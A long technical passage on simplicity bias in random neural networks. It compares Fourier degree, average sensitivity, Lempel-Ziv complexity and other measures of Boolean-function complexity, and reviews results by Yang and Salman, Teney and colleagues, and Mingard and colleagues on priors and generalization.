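The squared Fourier coefficients of a Boolean function f add up to 1, because f² is 1 everywhere and the product of two different parities averages to zero. The Fourier weight at degree k, W_k, is the share of this total that comes from sets of k bits. The Fourier degree is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. For AND on two bits, the weights at degrees 0, 1 and 2 are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the degree is 2.

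Average sensitivity is the sum of degree times weight:

s(f) = Σ_k k W_k.

The formula can be derived by flipping one bit at a time. Flipping bit i of an input changes the sign of every parity that contains i, so f changes by twice the sum of the terms that contain i. The size of this change is 2 if the label flips and 0 if it does not. Halving the change, squaring it and averaging over all inputs therefore gives the fraction of inputs at which flipping bit i changes the label. This average also equals the sum of the squared coefficients of the sets that contain i. Summing over all n bits counts each set once for every bit in it, which gives the formula. For AND on two bits, the sum is 0 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.

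| Function of seven bits | Degree | W₀ | W₁ | W₂ to W₆ | W₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only if all seven bits are 1 | 7 | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0.029 | 0.0002 |
| Copy one bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if two particular bits agree | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 7 | 0 | 0.684 | 0.219 | 0.098 |
| Parity | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all functions | 6.9 | 0.008 | 0.055 | 0.930 | 0.008 |

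Reordering the input bits or swapping the two labels does not change the weights. The weight at degree 0 is the square of the average label, (1 − 2p)², where p is the fraction of inputs labelled 1. This weight carries the same information as label entropy, so the expansion separates label balance from everything else about the function.

### Why degree alone is fragile

The function that is 1 only if all seven bits are 1 differs from a constant on a single input, yet it has the highest possible degree. So does every function that is 1 on an odd number of inputs. The coefficient of the full parity χ, multiplied by 2^n, is the sum of f(x)χ(x) over all inputs. Since χ sums to zero over all inputs, this equals twice the sum of χ over the inputs labelled 1. That sum has an odd number of terms, each +1 or −1, so it cannot be zero. The coefficient is therefore non-zero and the degree is n.

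Changing any one entry in the truth table of the copying function raises its degree from 1 to 7 but hardly changes its Fourier weights. The coefficient of the copied bit falls from 1 to 63/64, so 97% of the weight stays at degree 1.

This makes degree a poor measure for random networks. About 93% of all seven-bit functions have degree 7. For a random perceptron with 0/1 inputs and no bias term, every number of ones in the truth table from 0 to 127 is equally likely, so at least half of the draws also have degree 7.

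Fourier weight has other limitations. Parity is the most complex function by this measure, as it is by average sensitivity. Fourier weight can also fail to separate a regular function from a random one. For example, the Boolean inner product of two groups of three bits has a short formula, but its 64 coefficients are each +1/8 or −1/8, so its weight at every degree equals the average over all six-bit Boolean functions.

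### Huang's theorem

Degree also has a connection to sensitivity, but to the worst case and not to the average. The worst-case sensitivity of f is the largest number of single-bit flips that change the label of any one input. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that

worst-case sensitivity ≥ √(degree).

This settled a question that had been open for about thirty years. For the proof, suppose f has degree n, and mark every input whose label equals the full parity. The full parity has a non-zero coefficient, so the marked inputs are not exactly half of all inputs, and either they or the unmarked inputs form a majority. Neighbouring inputs have opposite parities, so two neighbours within the same group have different labels. It is then enough to show that any set of more than half of the inputs contains one with at least √n neighbours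 in the set. Gotsman and Linial had found this link between the two problems in 1992.

Huang solved the remaining problem by giving each pair of neighbouring inputs a sign, +1 or −1, so that the resulting matrix has only the eigenvalues √n and −√n, half of each. Keeping only the rows and columns of more than half of the inputs leaves a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at least √n. That eigenvalue cannot exceed the largest number of kept neighbours that any kept input has, so some kept input has at least √n of them, which proves the claim. If the degree d is less than n, the same argument works on the d bits of a largest parity, with the other bits fixed.

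The bound is tight, since an AND of three groups, each an OR of three bits, has degree 9 and worst-case sensitivity 3. In the other direction, earlier results imply that worst-case sensitivity is at most the square of the degree. A function with low worst-case sensitivity also has a shallow decision tree.

For seven bits, the theorem guarantees only that a function of degree 7 has an input with at least three sensitive bits. It does not constrain average sensitivity, which is what the experiments on random networks measure. For example, the AND of n bits has degree n and worst-case sensitivity n, but its average sensitivity is only 2n/2^n. The theorem also does not relate degree to compressibility. Parity, for example, has the highest degree but a short description.

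### The spectrum of a wide random network

Valle Pérez and colleagues had found simplicity bias by sampling ReLU networks. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) used Fourier analysis to test whether it holds for other architectures. They treat low-degree functions as simple, but acknowledge that this notion of complexity is imperfect.

Like De Palma and colleagues' proof, the calculation starts from the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network are jointly Gaussian. The outputs for two inputs that differ in h of their n bits have correlation F(1 − 2h/n), and the table of these correlations for all pairs of inputs is the network's kernel.

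The parities are eigenfunctions of this kernel: multiplying a parity by the kernel and averaging over inputs returns the same parity times a number. To check this, describe a second input y by the flips that turn x into y, and let z have −1 at each flipped bit and +1 elsewhere. Then χ_S(y) = χ_S(x) χ_S(z), while the correlation depends only on z. The factor χ_S(x) comes out of the average and leaves

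μ_k = average over all z of χ_S(z) F((z₁ + … + z_n)/n),

where k is the number of bits in S. By symmetry, all parities of k bits share the same eigenvalue. A random network's output, scaled to variance 1, is then

f(x) = Σ_S √μ_k ω_S χ_S(x), with k the size of S,

where the ω_S are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The expected weight at degree k is the number of sets of that size times the eigenvalue, C(n,k) μ_k. If one degree holds most of the weight, a typical random network looks like a function of that degree.

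These weights describe the raw output, before its sign decides the label. The labels have different weights, which follow from the same formula. Two Gaussian outputs with correlation ρ have signs with correlation (2/π) arcsin ρ, so replacing F by (2/π) arcsin F gives the expected weights of the Boolean function. For seven input bits and no bias terms, the two calculations give these percentages:

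| Random network | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degrees 4–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, raw output | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One hidden ReLU layer, raw output | 34 | 50 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Two hidden ReLU layers, raw output | 51 | 31 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Perceptron, labels | 0 | 71 | 0 | 21 | 7 |
| One hidden ReLU layer, labels | 23 | 37 | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| Two hidden ReLU layers, labels | 35 | 26 | 17 | 10 | 12 |
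| Function picked uniformly at random | 1 | 5 | 16 | 27 | 50 |

Taking the sign moves weight to higher degrees, because describing a sharp step between labels takes many parities. All the random networks still have far less weight at degrees 4 to 7 than a function picked uniformly at random. The second hidden layer lowers the average sensitivity mainly by moving weight from degree 1 to degree 0, while the total at degree 3 and above stays at about 22%. On this small system, the extra layer mostly makes the labels less balanced, which can also be seen in the label entropy.

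### Activation, weight variance and depth

Yang and Salman repeated the sampling experiment with 10,000 draws from networks of the standard size, on inputs coded −1 and +1. With ReLU units, a single function made up more than 10% of the draws. When they switched to erf, a squashing function much like tanh, and raised the weight variance, repeated functions became rarer. At a variance of 4, every draw gave a different function.

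The eigenvalues explain the contrast. For the ReLU network, with weight and bias variances of 2, more than 80% of the raw output's Fourier weight is at degree 0, so a typical network is almost constant. An erf network without bias terms gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so it has no Fourier weight at even degrees. Most of its Fourier weight is at degree 1, split among seven parities. Many different functions have most of their Fourier weight there, and few recur in a small sample. Raising the weight variance shifts Fourier weight from degree 1 to higher odd degrees.

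The sampling result is weak evidence that the bias had disappeared. Ten thousand draws form about 50 million pairs, so finding no repeats shows only that the probability of two draws agreeing is at most about one in ten million. A prior can meet that condition and still favour some functions over others by many orders of magnitude. The spectrum is better evidence, because in an erf network with 32 layers and a weight variance of 4, all the eigenvalues at odd degrees are equal.

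Depth has a less uniform effect. Yang and Salman computed spectra for 128 input bits and up to 128 hidden layers, and found the depth at which each degree could hold its largest share of the weight. That depth increased with the degree for ReLU networks, and also for erf networks when odd and even degrees are considered separately. Adding layers beyond that depth reduced the degree's share. The effect was much stronger for erf than for ReLU.

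They also proved that one weak form of simplicity bias holds for every fully connected network of this kind:

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

A random walk explains this order. F is a power series with no negative coefficients, so it is enough to consider a single power, ((z₁ + … + z_n)/n)^m. Multiplying it out amounts to choosing m bits at random, with repetition, where repeated choices of the same bit cancel in pairs. The eigenvalue is the probability that exactly the bits in S remain. If the sizes of two sets differ by an even number, the smaller set is at least as likely to remain.

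The theorem compares individual parities, and there are many more parities of three bits than of one, so a higher degree can still hold more total weight. A flat spectrum also satisfies the inequalities. Yang and Salman therefore conclude that simplicity bias depends on the activation function, the variances and the depth, and is not universal.

Yang and Salman's analysis does not apply exactly to the original seven-bit experiments, which coded inputs as 0 and 1. With that coding, the correlation between two outputs depends on how many ones each input contains as well as on how many bits differ, and the parities are no longer exact eigenfunctions. Yang and Salman expected more weight at low degrees in this case. When they repeated the sampling with 0/1 inputs, they again found a strong bias for ReLU and a bias for erf that weakened as the weight variance grew.

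### The fully chaotic limit

With very large weights, a tanh or erf unit outputs approximately the sign of its input. In the wide limit without bias terms, each layer of such units changes the correlation between two inputs from ρ to (2/π) arcsin ρ. Two seven-bit inputs that differ in one bit have a correlation of 0.71, which falls to 0.51 after one layer, 0.34 after two and about 0.01 after ten.

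Suppose the correlation between the outputs for any two different inputs reaches zero, while each output keeps its variance of 1. The kernel is then diagonal. In the formula for μ_k, only the z without any flips contributes, and χ_S equals 1 there, so

μ_k = 2^(−n) for every k.

The spectrum is flat. The expected weight at degree k is C(n,k)/2^n, the same as for functions picked uniformly at random, and the average sensitivity is n/2. Jointly Gaussian numbers with zero correlation are independent, so the 2^n labels behave like 2^n fair coin tosses. Every truth table has the probability

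P(f) = 2^(−2^n),

and no measure of complexity can correlate with P(f).

Symmetry can prevent a network from reaching this limit. In an erf network without bias terms, on inputs coded −1 and +1, the eigenvalues at even degrees are zero at every depth, and those at odd degrees become 2 × 2^(−n). The prior is then uniform over the 2^64 seven-bit functions that give opposite inputs opposite labels. The 32-layer network of Yang and Salman behaves this way.

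Bias terms stop the correlation from reaching zero, because they add the same random number to the signals from all inputs. If every pair of different inputs keeps a correlation c, each output is the sum of a shared random offset and an independent part. The probability of a function then depends only on how many inputs it labels 1, so the prior would still favour low label entropy but not any particular pattern of labels. As the weight variance grows with the bias variance fixed, c tends to zero and the prior becomes uniform again.

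A prior can have a nearly flat spectrum and still be far from uniform. With seven bits and c = 0.01, μ₀ is 0.018 and all the other eigenvalues are 0.008, so more than 98% of the expected weight of the raw output lies outside degree 0. Yet each constant function is several trillion times as probable as the average function, because the small correlations combine across 8,128 pairs of inputs. Expected Fourier weight, like P(K), describes a typical draw, and it can fail to reflect large differences in P(f).

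### Average degree in very deep networks

Yang and Salman show that as the number of input bits grows, the expected weight of the raw output at degree k tends to the coefficient of t^k in the power series of F(t). For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no bias terms, the series starts with 0.32 + 0.50t + 0.16t². They also show that when the number of input bits is large, the largest eigenvalues are nearly the same for inputs on the Boolean cube, inputs on a sphere and Gaussian inputs.

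Multiplying each coefficient by its degree and adding up the results gives F′(1), so the expected average degree of the raw output is F′(1). This is the same slope that determines the distance to the nearest differently labelled input in De Palma and colleagues' theorem. By the chain rule, each layer multiplies it by a fixed factor once the variances have settled. For ReLU layers without bias terms, the factor is exactly 1, so the average degree stays at 1 at any depth. As depth increases, more of the Fourier weight still collects at degree 0, and the small remainder moves to higher degrees, which keeps the average constant. For tanh or erf with large network weights, the average degree grows exponentially with depth.

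*Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2024) studies this limit for inputs on a sphere. The angular power spectrum, which measures how much of a function is at each frequency on the sphere, replaces the weight at each degree. The paper classifies networks as low-disorder, sparse or high-disorder according to how this spectrum behaves as depth goes to infinity, and it places ReLU networks in the sparse class. That fits the calculation above, where nearly all the weight is at degree 0 and a small remainder is spread over high degrees.

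*Critical Points of Random Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a matching classification using a geometric measure, the expected number of points where a wide random network on the sphere is locally flat, such as peaks, valleys and saddles. A single spectral parameter determines how this number changes as layers are added.

These results concern raw outputs, and labels behave differently. The average degree of the labels equals their average sensitivity, which is about (2/π)√(n F′(1)) for large n. With 1,000 input bits and F′(1) = 1, the average degree is about 1 for the raw output and about 20 for the labels.

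### Frequency on real-valued inputs

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) directly measured the complexity of finite random networks with real-valued inputs. Most of their networks have two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and one real-valued output. They drew the weights uniformly from a common initialization range, scaled by an adjustable factor, and evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid to produce a small greyscale image of the function.

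They applied three kinds of measure to each image. The first is the average frequency in its discrete Fourier transform,

C(f) = Σ |f̃(k)| × ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|,

where f̃(k) is the coefficient of the wave with frequency k, and ‖k‖ is the length of the vector k. The second replaces waves with Chebyshev polynomials and frequency with polynomial order. For the third, they rounded the outputs to ten levels, read the grid column by column and counted the entries in the dictionary that a Lempel-Ziv compressor builds. Different reading orders made very little difference.

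Fourier degree counts how many inputs act together, whereas frequency measures how rapidly a function oscillates. A function can therefore have a high frequency even if it depends on only one input. Frequency also overstates the complexity of some simple functions. The Fourier transform treats the grid as repeating, so the ramp f(x) = x₁ has a sharp jump at the edge. The ramp has polynomial order 1, but its average frequency on this grid is about 9, compared with about 24 for white noise.

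Despite such differences, the measures were closely correlated across the random networks, and they responded in the same way to changes in architecture:

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU units (smoother relatives of ReLU) | Low, with a slight rise as depth or weight size grows |
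| Tanh, Gaussian and sine units | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalization (rescales each layer's signals to a fixed mean and variance) | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections (add a layer's input to its output) | Keep complexity near the minimum at any depth, for all activations |
| Gating (multiplies the signals of units together) | Raises complexity with depth and weight size, even for ReLU |
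| Width | None |

The ReLU result occurs because, without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant only rescales the output, which doesn't change the frequency measure. With tanh, larger weights push more units into their flat regions and make the steps between those regions sharper.

Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, which can be seen in random networks and is not necessarily low. As an extreme case, they built a network with a single layer of sine units, one for each frequency, and random output weights. Its spectrum is flat by design, and its functions look like white noise, much like those in the chaotic limit.

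Teney and colleagues report that virtually all random ReLU networks had low complexity. This claim about typical draws is stronger than the nearly flat P(K) that Mingard and colleagues found for a tanh network on seven-bit inputs. The results are hard to compare because Teney and colleagues measured smooth outputs over two inputs, while Mingard and colleagues measured labels, whose sharp steps add weight at high degrees. The Fourier and polynomial measures require a full grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so Teney and colleagues used them only for two inputs.

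They tested larger models with the Lempel-Ziv measure alone. In each of 1,000 runs, they gave random weights to GPT-2, a transformer language model, supplied one random token (a unit of text) and let the model generate 100 more by always choosing the most probable next token. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the model's GELU units with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh, sine or SELU units made them more complex. This test is less direct than the one on grids because the model's output becomes part of its input, so a repetitive sequence may come from that feedback loop as well as from a simple rule for the next token.

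## Where the measures agree and disagree about the same prior

Most of the experiments so far scored random networks with one complexity proxy at a time. Scoring the same functions with all the proxies shows which conclusions about the networks depend on the choice of proxy.

| Function of seven bits | Label entropy | LZ complexity | DNF terms | CSR | Average sensitivity | Fourier degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
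| Always 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND of all seven bits | 0.07 | 17.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 7 |
| Copy the last bit | 1 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR of the last two bits | 1 | 28 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Majority | 1 | 70 | 35 | 0.55 | 2.19 | 7 |
| Parity | 1 | 91 | 64 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Typical random function | 0.99 | high (up to 179) | roughly 15–35 | 0.99 | 3.5 | 7 |

The truth table of majority splits into ten words in each direction, which gives 70. Its DNF needs one term for each of the 35 sets of four input bits. The range for a random function comes from a rough count. A random table has about 64 ones, and a single term can cover a pair of neighbouring ones, a group of four in about 42 places, or a group of eight in about two. Covering the ones with pairs alone would take about 35 terms, and covering them with only groups of four and eight would take about 15.

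If 0.99 and 1 count as a tie, the six measures rank 15 of the 21 pairs of functions consistently. The order of the other six pairs depends on the measure. Fourier degree places AND above copying and XOR, and CSR places copying and XOR above majority.

The last two reversals are more serious because they concern the difference between a regular function and a random one. Parity has much lower LZ complexity than a random function, but a larger DNF and higher average sensitivity. Majority has much lower LZ complexity and sensitivity than a random function, but needs at least as many DNF terms as a typical one. A single network unit with seven equal weights and a suitable threshold can compute majority, so in this case DNF size is a poor indicator of how hard the function is for a network to express.

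### Five proxies on one sample of functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared five proxies on the functions from 10^8 random draws of the standard 7-bit network and found that all five were correlated. The proxies were LZ complexity, label entropy, DNF size, CSR and generalization complexity, which counts label changes at distances one and two. The sample generally contained more distinct functions at higher complexity, even though each simple function appeared more often.

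What can be concluded from this agreement depends on how the functions were sampled. Among functions picked uniformly at random, nearly all have an entropy above 0.97, a CSR close to 1 and a sensitivity near 3.5, which leaves little variation to correlate. Functions drawn from a random network vary more, but the sample then consists mostly of functions that such networks tend to produce. Random ReLU networks almost never compute parity, the function on which the proxies disagree most, so parity was very probably missing from the plots. The correlations therefore show agreement only on the functions that random networks usually produce, which is not enough to establish that one proxy can replace another for an arbitrary function.

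Mingard and colleagues cite this agreement as a reason to think that their results do not depend on the choice of LZ complexity as the measure. They add that Bhattamishra and colleagues found similar agreement between sensitivity and other measures for LSTMs and transformers, two types of network designed for sequences. They also find the agreement interesting in light of Huang's theorem, but the theorem constrains only worst-case sensitivity, and experiments on random networks usually measure average sensitivity.

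### Ordered and chaotic networks under three proxies

A more direct test is to keep the network fixed and change the complexity measure. Mingard and colleagues did this in an appendix to their 2023 paper, using ten-layer tanh networks with seven inputs. They compared an ordered network with a chaotic one (the paper's standard examples are σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8, respectively), and used functions chosen uniformly at random as a reference. They plotted the prior over complexity, P(K), for LZ complexity, label entropy and the size of a Boolean expression. For expression size, they took the smaller of the DNF and the CNF, so swapping the two labels no longer changes the value.

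The three plots differed in detail. Under every proxy, though, the chaotic network was much closer to uniform sampling than the ordered network was.

Label entropy measures only class balance, and it differs between the two networks, so part of the contrast is that the ordered network more often gives most inputs the same label. LZ complexity and expression size also tend to be low for unbalanced functions, so their agreement with entropy does not show that the networks differ in any other way.

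The rank plot of P(f) provides a check that needs no complexity proxy, because it uses only how often each function appears. At σ_w = 1, the plot is close to that of a ReLU network and to Zipf's law, but it moves away from Zipf's law as σ_w grows. With ten layers and σ_w = 4 or 8, every function in a sample of 10^8 draws appeared exactly once. The prior is therefore much less concentrated in the chaotic regime.

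Without repeats, counting also cannot measure how strongly the network with σ_w = 8 still favours simple functions. The estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average one relies on the same kind of straight-line extrapolation that Mingard and colleagues used to count functions at low LZ values. A smaller system with five inputs provides some support. There, they could sample the constant functions even at σ_w = 8, and P(K) grew exponentially with K.

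Typical draws from this network are complex, even though its estimated bias toward simple functions is a factor of 10^25. A rough calculation shows how large the factor would have to be to change that. LZ complexity takes about fifty different values on 128-bit tables. For P(K) to be flat, the two constant functions at the lowest value would have to make up about 2% of all draws, or 1% each. A probability of 1% is about 3 × 10^36 times the average of 3 × 10^-39, which is eleven orders of magnitude more than the estimated bias.

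### What changes with the proxy

Every proxy tried so far, including LZ complexity, Fourier weight and the frequencies in *Neural Redshift*, supports the conclusion that random ReLU networks favour simple functions. These proxies have different flaws, so their agreement is less likely to come from a shared error than agreement among several compression programs would be.

The measured strength of the bias does depend on the proxy. Dingle and colleagues had already found this for maps other than neural networks: several complexity measures gave the same kind of upper bound, but with different constants a and b. Their rule for estimating the slope, a ≈ log₂(N) / max K, shows how much the constant can vary for seven-bit functions, where log₂(N) is 128:

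| Proxy | Largest value | Estimated slope a |
|---|---|---|
| LZ complexity | 179 (largest found in a random sample) | 0.72 |
| Connectives in the smaller of DNF and CNF | 447 | 0.29 |
| Average sensitivity | 7 | 18 |
| Label entropy | 1 | 128 |

Slopes of 18 and 0.72 can't be compared as measures of bias strength, because their units differ. Rescaling the proxies would not fully solve the problem, since typical functions also fall at different points on their scales. Under LZ complexity and label entropy, a typical random function is near the top, where the bound is close to the average probability. Under average sensitivity, it is in the middle, at 3.5, where the bound with b = 0 is 2^(−64), about 10^19 times the average probability. The bound is therefore fairly tight for most functions under LZ complexity but very loose under sensitivity.

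The shape of P(K) carries over even less well from one measure to another. P(K) is a histogram of random draws, and which functions share a bin depends on the complexity measure. For example, a seven-input perceptron with −1/1 coding and no bias term computes only balanced functions, so every draw has maximum label entropy and falls in the same bin. Random perceptrons therefore look at least as complex as functions picked uniformly at random under label entropy, but their mean sensitivity is 1.73, half the average over all functions, and their LZ complexity varies from draw to draw.

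Changing the scale can also skew the histogram, even when the functions stay in the same order. With inputs coded 0 and 1, the perceptron's distribution over the number of ones among its output labels is flat. When the same draws are plotted against label entropy, they concentrate at the high end, with 37% in the top tenth of the scale and only 2.3% in the bottom tenth.

The claim that the bias of ordered networks exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions depends on the complexity scale. In the abstract of the published version of their paper, Mingard and colleagues write that the bias "exactly counteracts" this growth, while in the main text they describe P(K) at σ_w = 1 as nearly flat. They measured this flatness in LZ units. In his thesis, Mingard (2025) gives a = 1 for the ordered regime and a < 1 for the chaotic one. The rank plots, which use no proxy, agree with this ordering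 of the two regimes. However, the exact value a = 1 requires a scale on which the number of functions doubles with each unit of K, and LZ complexity does not provide one. If the number grew at a constant exponential rate from 2 functions at K = 7 to nearly all 2^128 at K = 179, it would double about every 1.35 units.

A proxy can also have the right growth rate and still assign high complexity to a simple function. The number of functions with label entropy H is roughly 2^(128H), and for each number of ones this approximation is correct to within about four bits. Multiplying entropy by 128 therefore gives a scale on which the count doubles with almost every unit. On this scale, a function that copies one input bit has a complexity of 128, the same as a balanced table with no pattern.

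### A simple function that never appeared

Functions with equal complexity can also have very different probabilities. Mingard and colleagues estimated P(f) by dividing P(K) by the number of functions with complexity K. Many of the probabilities they measured directly were far higher than these estimates. They expected this, because the division gives an average over all functions with the same K, and the functions that appear repeatedly in a sample are the most probable ones.

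An extreme case is the five-bit agreement function, whose truth table repeats 1001. The tanh network with σ_w = 1 never produced it in 10^8 draws. LZ complexity, label entropy and CSR each give it the same value as the function that copies the fourth bit. The other measures distinguish the two functions, since the copying function has one DNF term, an average sensitivity of 1 and a Fourier degree of 1, while the agreement function has 2 on all three.

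These measures still differ on how unusual the agreement function is. Its degree of 2 is low, since most functions of five bits have degree 5, but its sensitivity of 2 is not far below the average of 2.5. Its absence is therefore less surprising under sensitivity than under degree or LZ complexity.

To account for such functions, Mingard and colleagues use the earlier result by Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis that simple but improbable outputs come from unusually simple inputs. For a network, the inputs to the map are the weight settings. A counting argument shows why this must be so. Suppose that each setting takes M bits to write down and that all settings are equally likely. A function with probability 2^(−q) then has 2^(M−q) settings. Anyone who knows the architecture can describe one of them in two steps: describe the function, which takes K(f) bits, and then give the setting's place in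 the list of all settings that produce it, which takes M − q bits. The total is

K(f) + M − q = M − (q − K(f)).

If q exceeds K(f) by d bits, every setting that produces f has a description about d bits shorter than M. Only about one setting in 2^d can be compressed that much. Functions at least d bits below the line P(f) = 2^(−K(f)) are produced only by such settings, so their total probability is at most 2^(−d), up to a constant factor. Weights are continuous, but Mingard and colleagues note that the argument still applies after rounding them to a finite grid.

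This explains why simple but improbable functions cannot take up much of the prior, but not why the agreement function is one of them and copying is not. The limit is also fairly loose here. If the agreement function's LZ complexity of 20 were its true complexity in bits, the line would allow a probability of about 10^-6. The function did not appear in 10^8 draws, which suggests a probability below about 3 × 10^-8, only five bits lower. Functions that far below the line could still make up about 3% of the prior.

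A more specific but untested explanation is the network's architecture. The tanh function is nearly linear for small inputs. At σ_w = 1 with small bias terms, the signals inside the network are small, so even ten layers may behave much like a perceptron, which is a single threshold unit. A perceptron can copy a bit, but it cannot compute whether two bits agree. None of the proxies in the table measures whether a perceptron can compute a function.

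### Class balance as a common cause

The measures could be correlated only because they all depend on class balance. A seven-bit function with three ones has an LZ complexity of at most 56, at most three DNF terms, a CSR of at most 0.19 and an average sensitivity of at most 0.33, wherever the ones are. Random ReLU networks produce many unbalanced functions, and their low values on all these measures would make the scatter plots slope upwards even if the measures were unrelated among balanced functions.

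The best reply to the class-balance objection is to compare functions with the same number of ones. In random perceptrons, those with lower LZ complexity were still more probable, so class balance does not account for the whole bias. However, this evidence addresses only part of the objection, because it covers one proxy and a network without hidden layers. Valle Pérez and colleagues did not repeat their grid of scatter plots for balanced functions alone.

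The four balanced functions in the table at the start of this section hint at what such a grid might show. LZ complexity, DNF size and average sensitivity all rank them in the same order: copying, XOR, majority, parity. Fourier degree gives the same order except that it ties majority and parity, while CSR ranks them differently. Class balance cannot explain the agreement, since all four functions are balanced. However, four well-known, hand-picked examples cannot show how strongly the measures are related on the balanced functions that networks actually produce.

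### Codes built from the prior

Another objection is that any uneven prior can be made to look like a preference for simplicity. For any distribution P(f), a Shannon code assigns each function a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits. If codeword length counts as the complexity K(f), then P(f) ≈ 2^(−K(f)) holds automatically, even for a network that is more likely to produce tables with no visible pattern. Observing Zipf's law doesn't rule out such a network, because shuffling the probabilities among all 2^128 functions would leave the rank plot unchanged but make almost all the frequent functions random-looking tables.

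Researchers did not design LZ complexity to fit neural networks, as the objection would require. Dingle and colleagues had already used this version of the 1976 word count on maps such as RNA folding when Valle Pérez and colleagues adopted it for neural networks. The two teams overlap, but the earlier maps contained no information about which Boolean functions a ReLU network prefers. Label entropy, DNF size and average sensitivity are also older than the neural network experiments.

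The test could also have failed, as it did for the random-matrix map of Dingle and colleagues. That map also has an uneven distribution, so unevenness alone is not enough to produce the pattern seen in neural networks.

Researchers still have some freedom, because they fit or estimate a and b after choosing the proxy. Changing these constants can move and tilt the line, but it cannot make a frequent function compressible. The objection is stronger against the DNF measure for networks with discrete weights, because Mingard derives that measure from the structure of those networks.

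### The choice of machine

A complexity proxy chosen in advance can still be the wrong one. The invariance theorem limits how much Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal machine, but a suitable machine can still make any particular string arbitrarily simple. In a review of the philosophical literature on this problem, Mingard and colleagues cite Tom Sterkenburg, who accepts that the choice becomes irrelevant with unlimited data but argues that formal justifications of Occam's razor then rest on the assumption that the data source is computable. They also cite a 2022 paper on Solomonoff prediction, an ideal method that weights hypotheses by algorithmic probability. The paper shows that the agreement between machines for very long strings does not carry over to computable approximations, the only ones anyone can use.

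Computable measures can disagree widely about the same function. The truth table of parity on 20 input bits has only about 40 Lempel-Ziv words, but its shortest DNF has 524,288 terms, and the gap grows with the length of the table. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior uses a computable measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This measure still depends on the choice of machine, because both the length and the running time do.

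Without a theorem, the evidence has to be empirical. Proxies that fail in different ways agree that the functions random ReLU networks often compute are simple. This agreement supports a general preference for simple functions, but it doesn't show which proxy is right when they disagree. For parity, the networks' behaviour favours sensitivity over LZ complexity. Parity's high sensitivity correctly suggests that wide random ReLU networks rarely compute it, as De Palma and colleagues concluded. Its low LZ complexity on long truth tables would allow parity to be common but doesn't imply that it is.

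## Predicting generalization when the target is a Boolean function

The generalization error of a trained network is the fraction of unseen inputs that it labels wrongly. A complexity measure could predict this error from the complexity of either the target, which is the function that supplied the labels, or the function that the network has learned. These two complexities can differ, because a network can fail by learning a function that is too simple for a complex target or too complex for a simple one.

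Boolean functions allow a direct test of both predictions, because the experimenter can write down the whole truth table, train the network on some of its entries and test it on the others.

### Error rises with the complexity of the target

Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the standard 7-bit network on many targets, with 500 random initializations and training sets for each. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples. On this task SGD often failed to fit all the training examples, even after many thousands of steps, so the researchers used a variant called advSGD. It tracks the recent errors on each example and puts examples with more errors into batches more often.

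The generalization error rose with the LZ complexity of the target. Valle Pérez and colleagues also plotted the error against generalization complexity, expression size and label entropy, and concluded that entropy predicts the error less accurately than LZ or generalization complexity does.

Class balance could still explain part of the result. If a target has eight ones among its 128 labels, a network that always outputs 0 is right on 94% of inputs without learning any pattern. To rule this out, the researchers fixed the label entropy at 1, so every target had 64 ones. They used a smaller network, with two hidden layers of 20 units, and 64 training examples drawn with replacement. The error still varied considerably between targets and rose with both LZ complexity and generalization complexity.

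The researchers measured the error in this control over all 128 inputs, including those in the training set. The training set contains only about 50 distinct inputs, because its 64 examples were drawn with replacement. A network that fits its training examples and guesses everywhere else would therefore have an error of about 30%, so the control's error values should be compared with that baseline rather than 50%.

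### Targets drawn from the network itself

For their main training runs, Valle Pérez and colleagues generated targets by drawing random weights for the same network they then trained. A simple target was therefore also a probable one, and either property could have made it easy to learn. The entropy control does not address this flaw.

A network could generalize well even if its prior did not favor simple functions. Suppose the prior puts nearly all its probability on 1,000 patternless truth tables, and training samples from the functions that fit the examples, in proportion to their prior probability. If the target is one of the 1,000 tables, twenty examples will almost always rule out the other 999, and the network will generalize nearly perfectly.

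Results at the top of the LZ scale suggest that probability does matter. When the targets were truly random tables, the error was at least as high as that of random guessing. However, the network did well on some functions with maximal LZ complexity, which Valle Pérez and colleagues attribute to the functions being simple in a way that LZ doesn't capture. But the network had produced those functions itself, so the result would also be expected if networks simply learn functions to which they already give a high probability.

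### Targets built without a network

Mingard and colleagues avoided this problem because they suspected that networks might have biases other than simplicity. For each chosen number of ones, they randomly shuffled a table with that many ones up to a million times. They then grouped the tables by LZ complexity and took one table from each group as a target.

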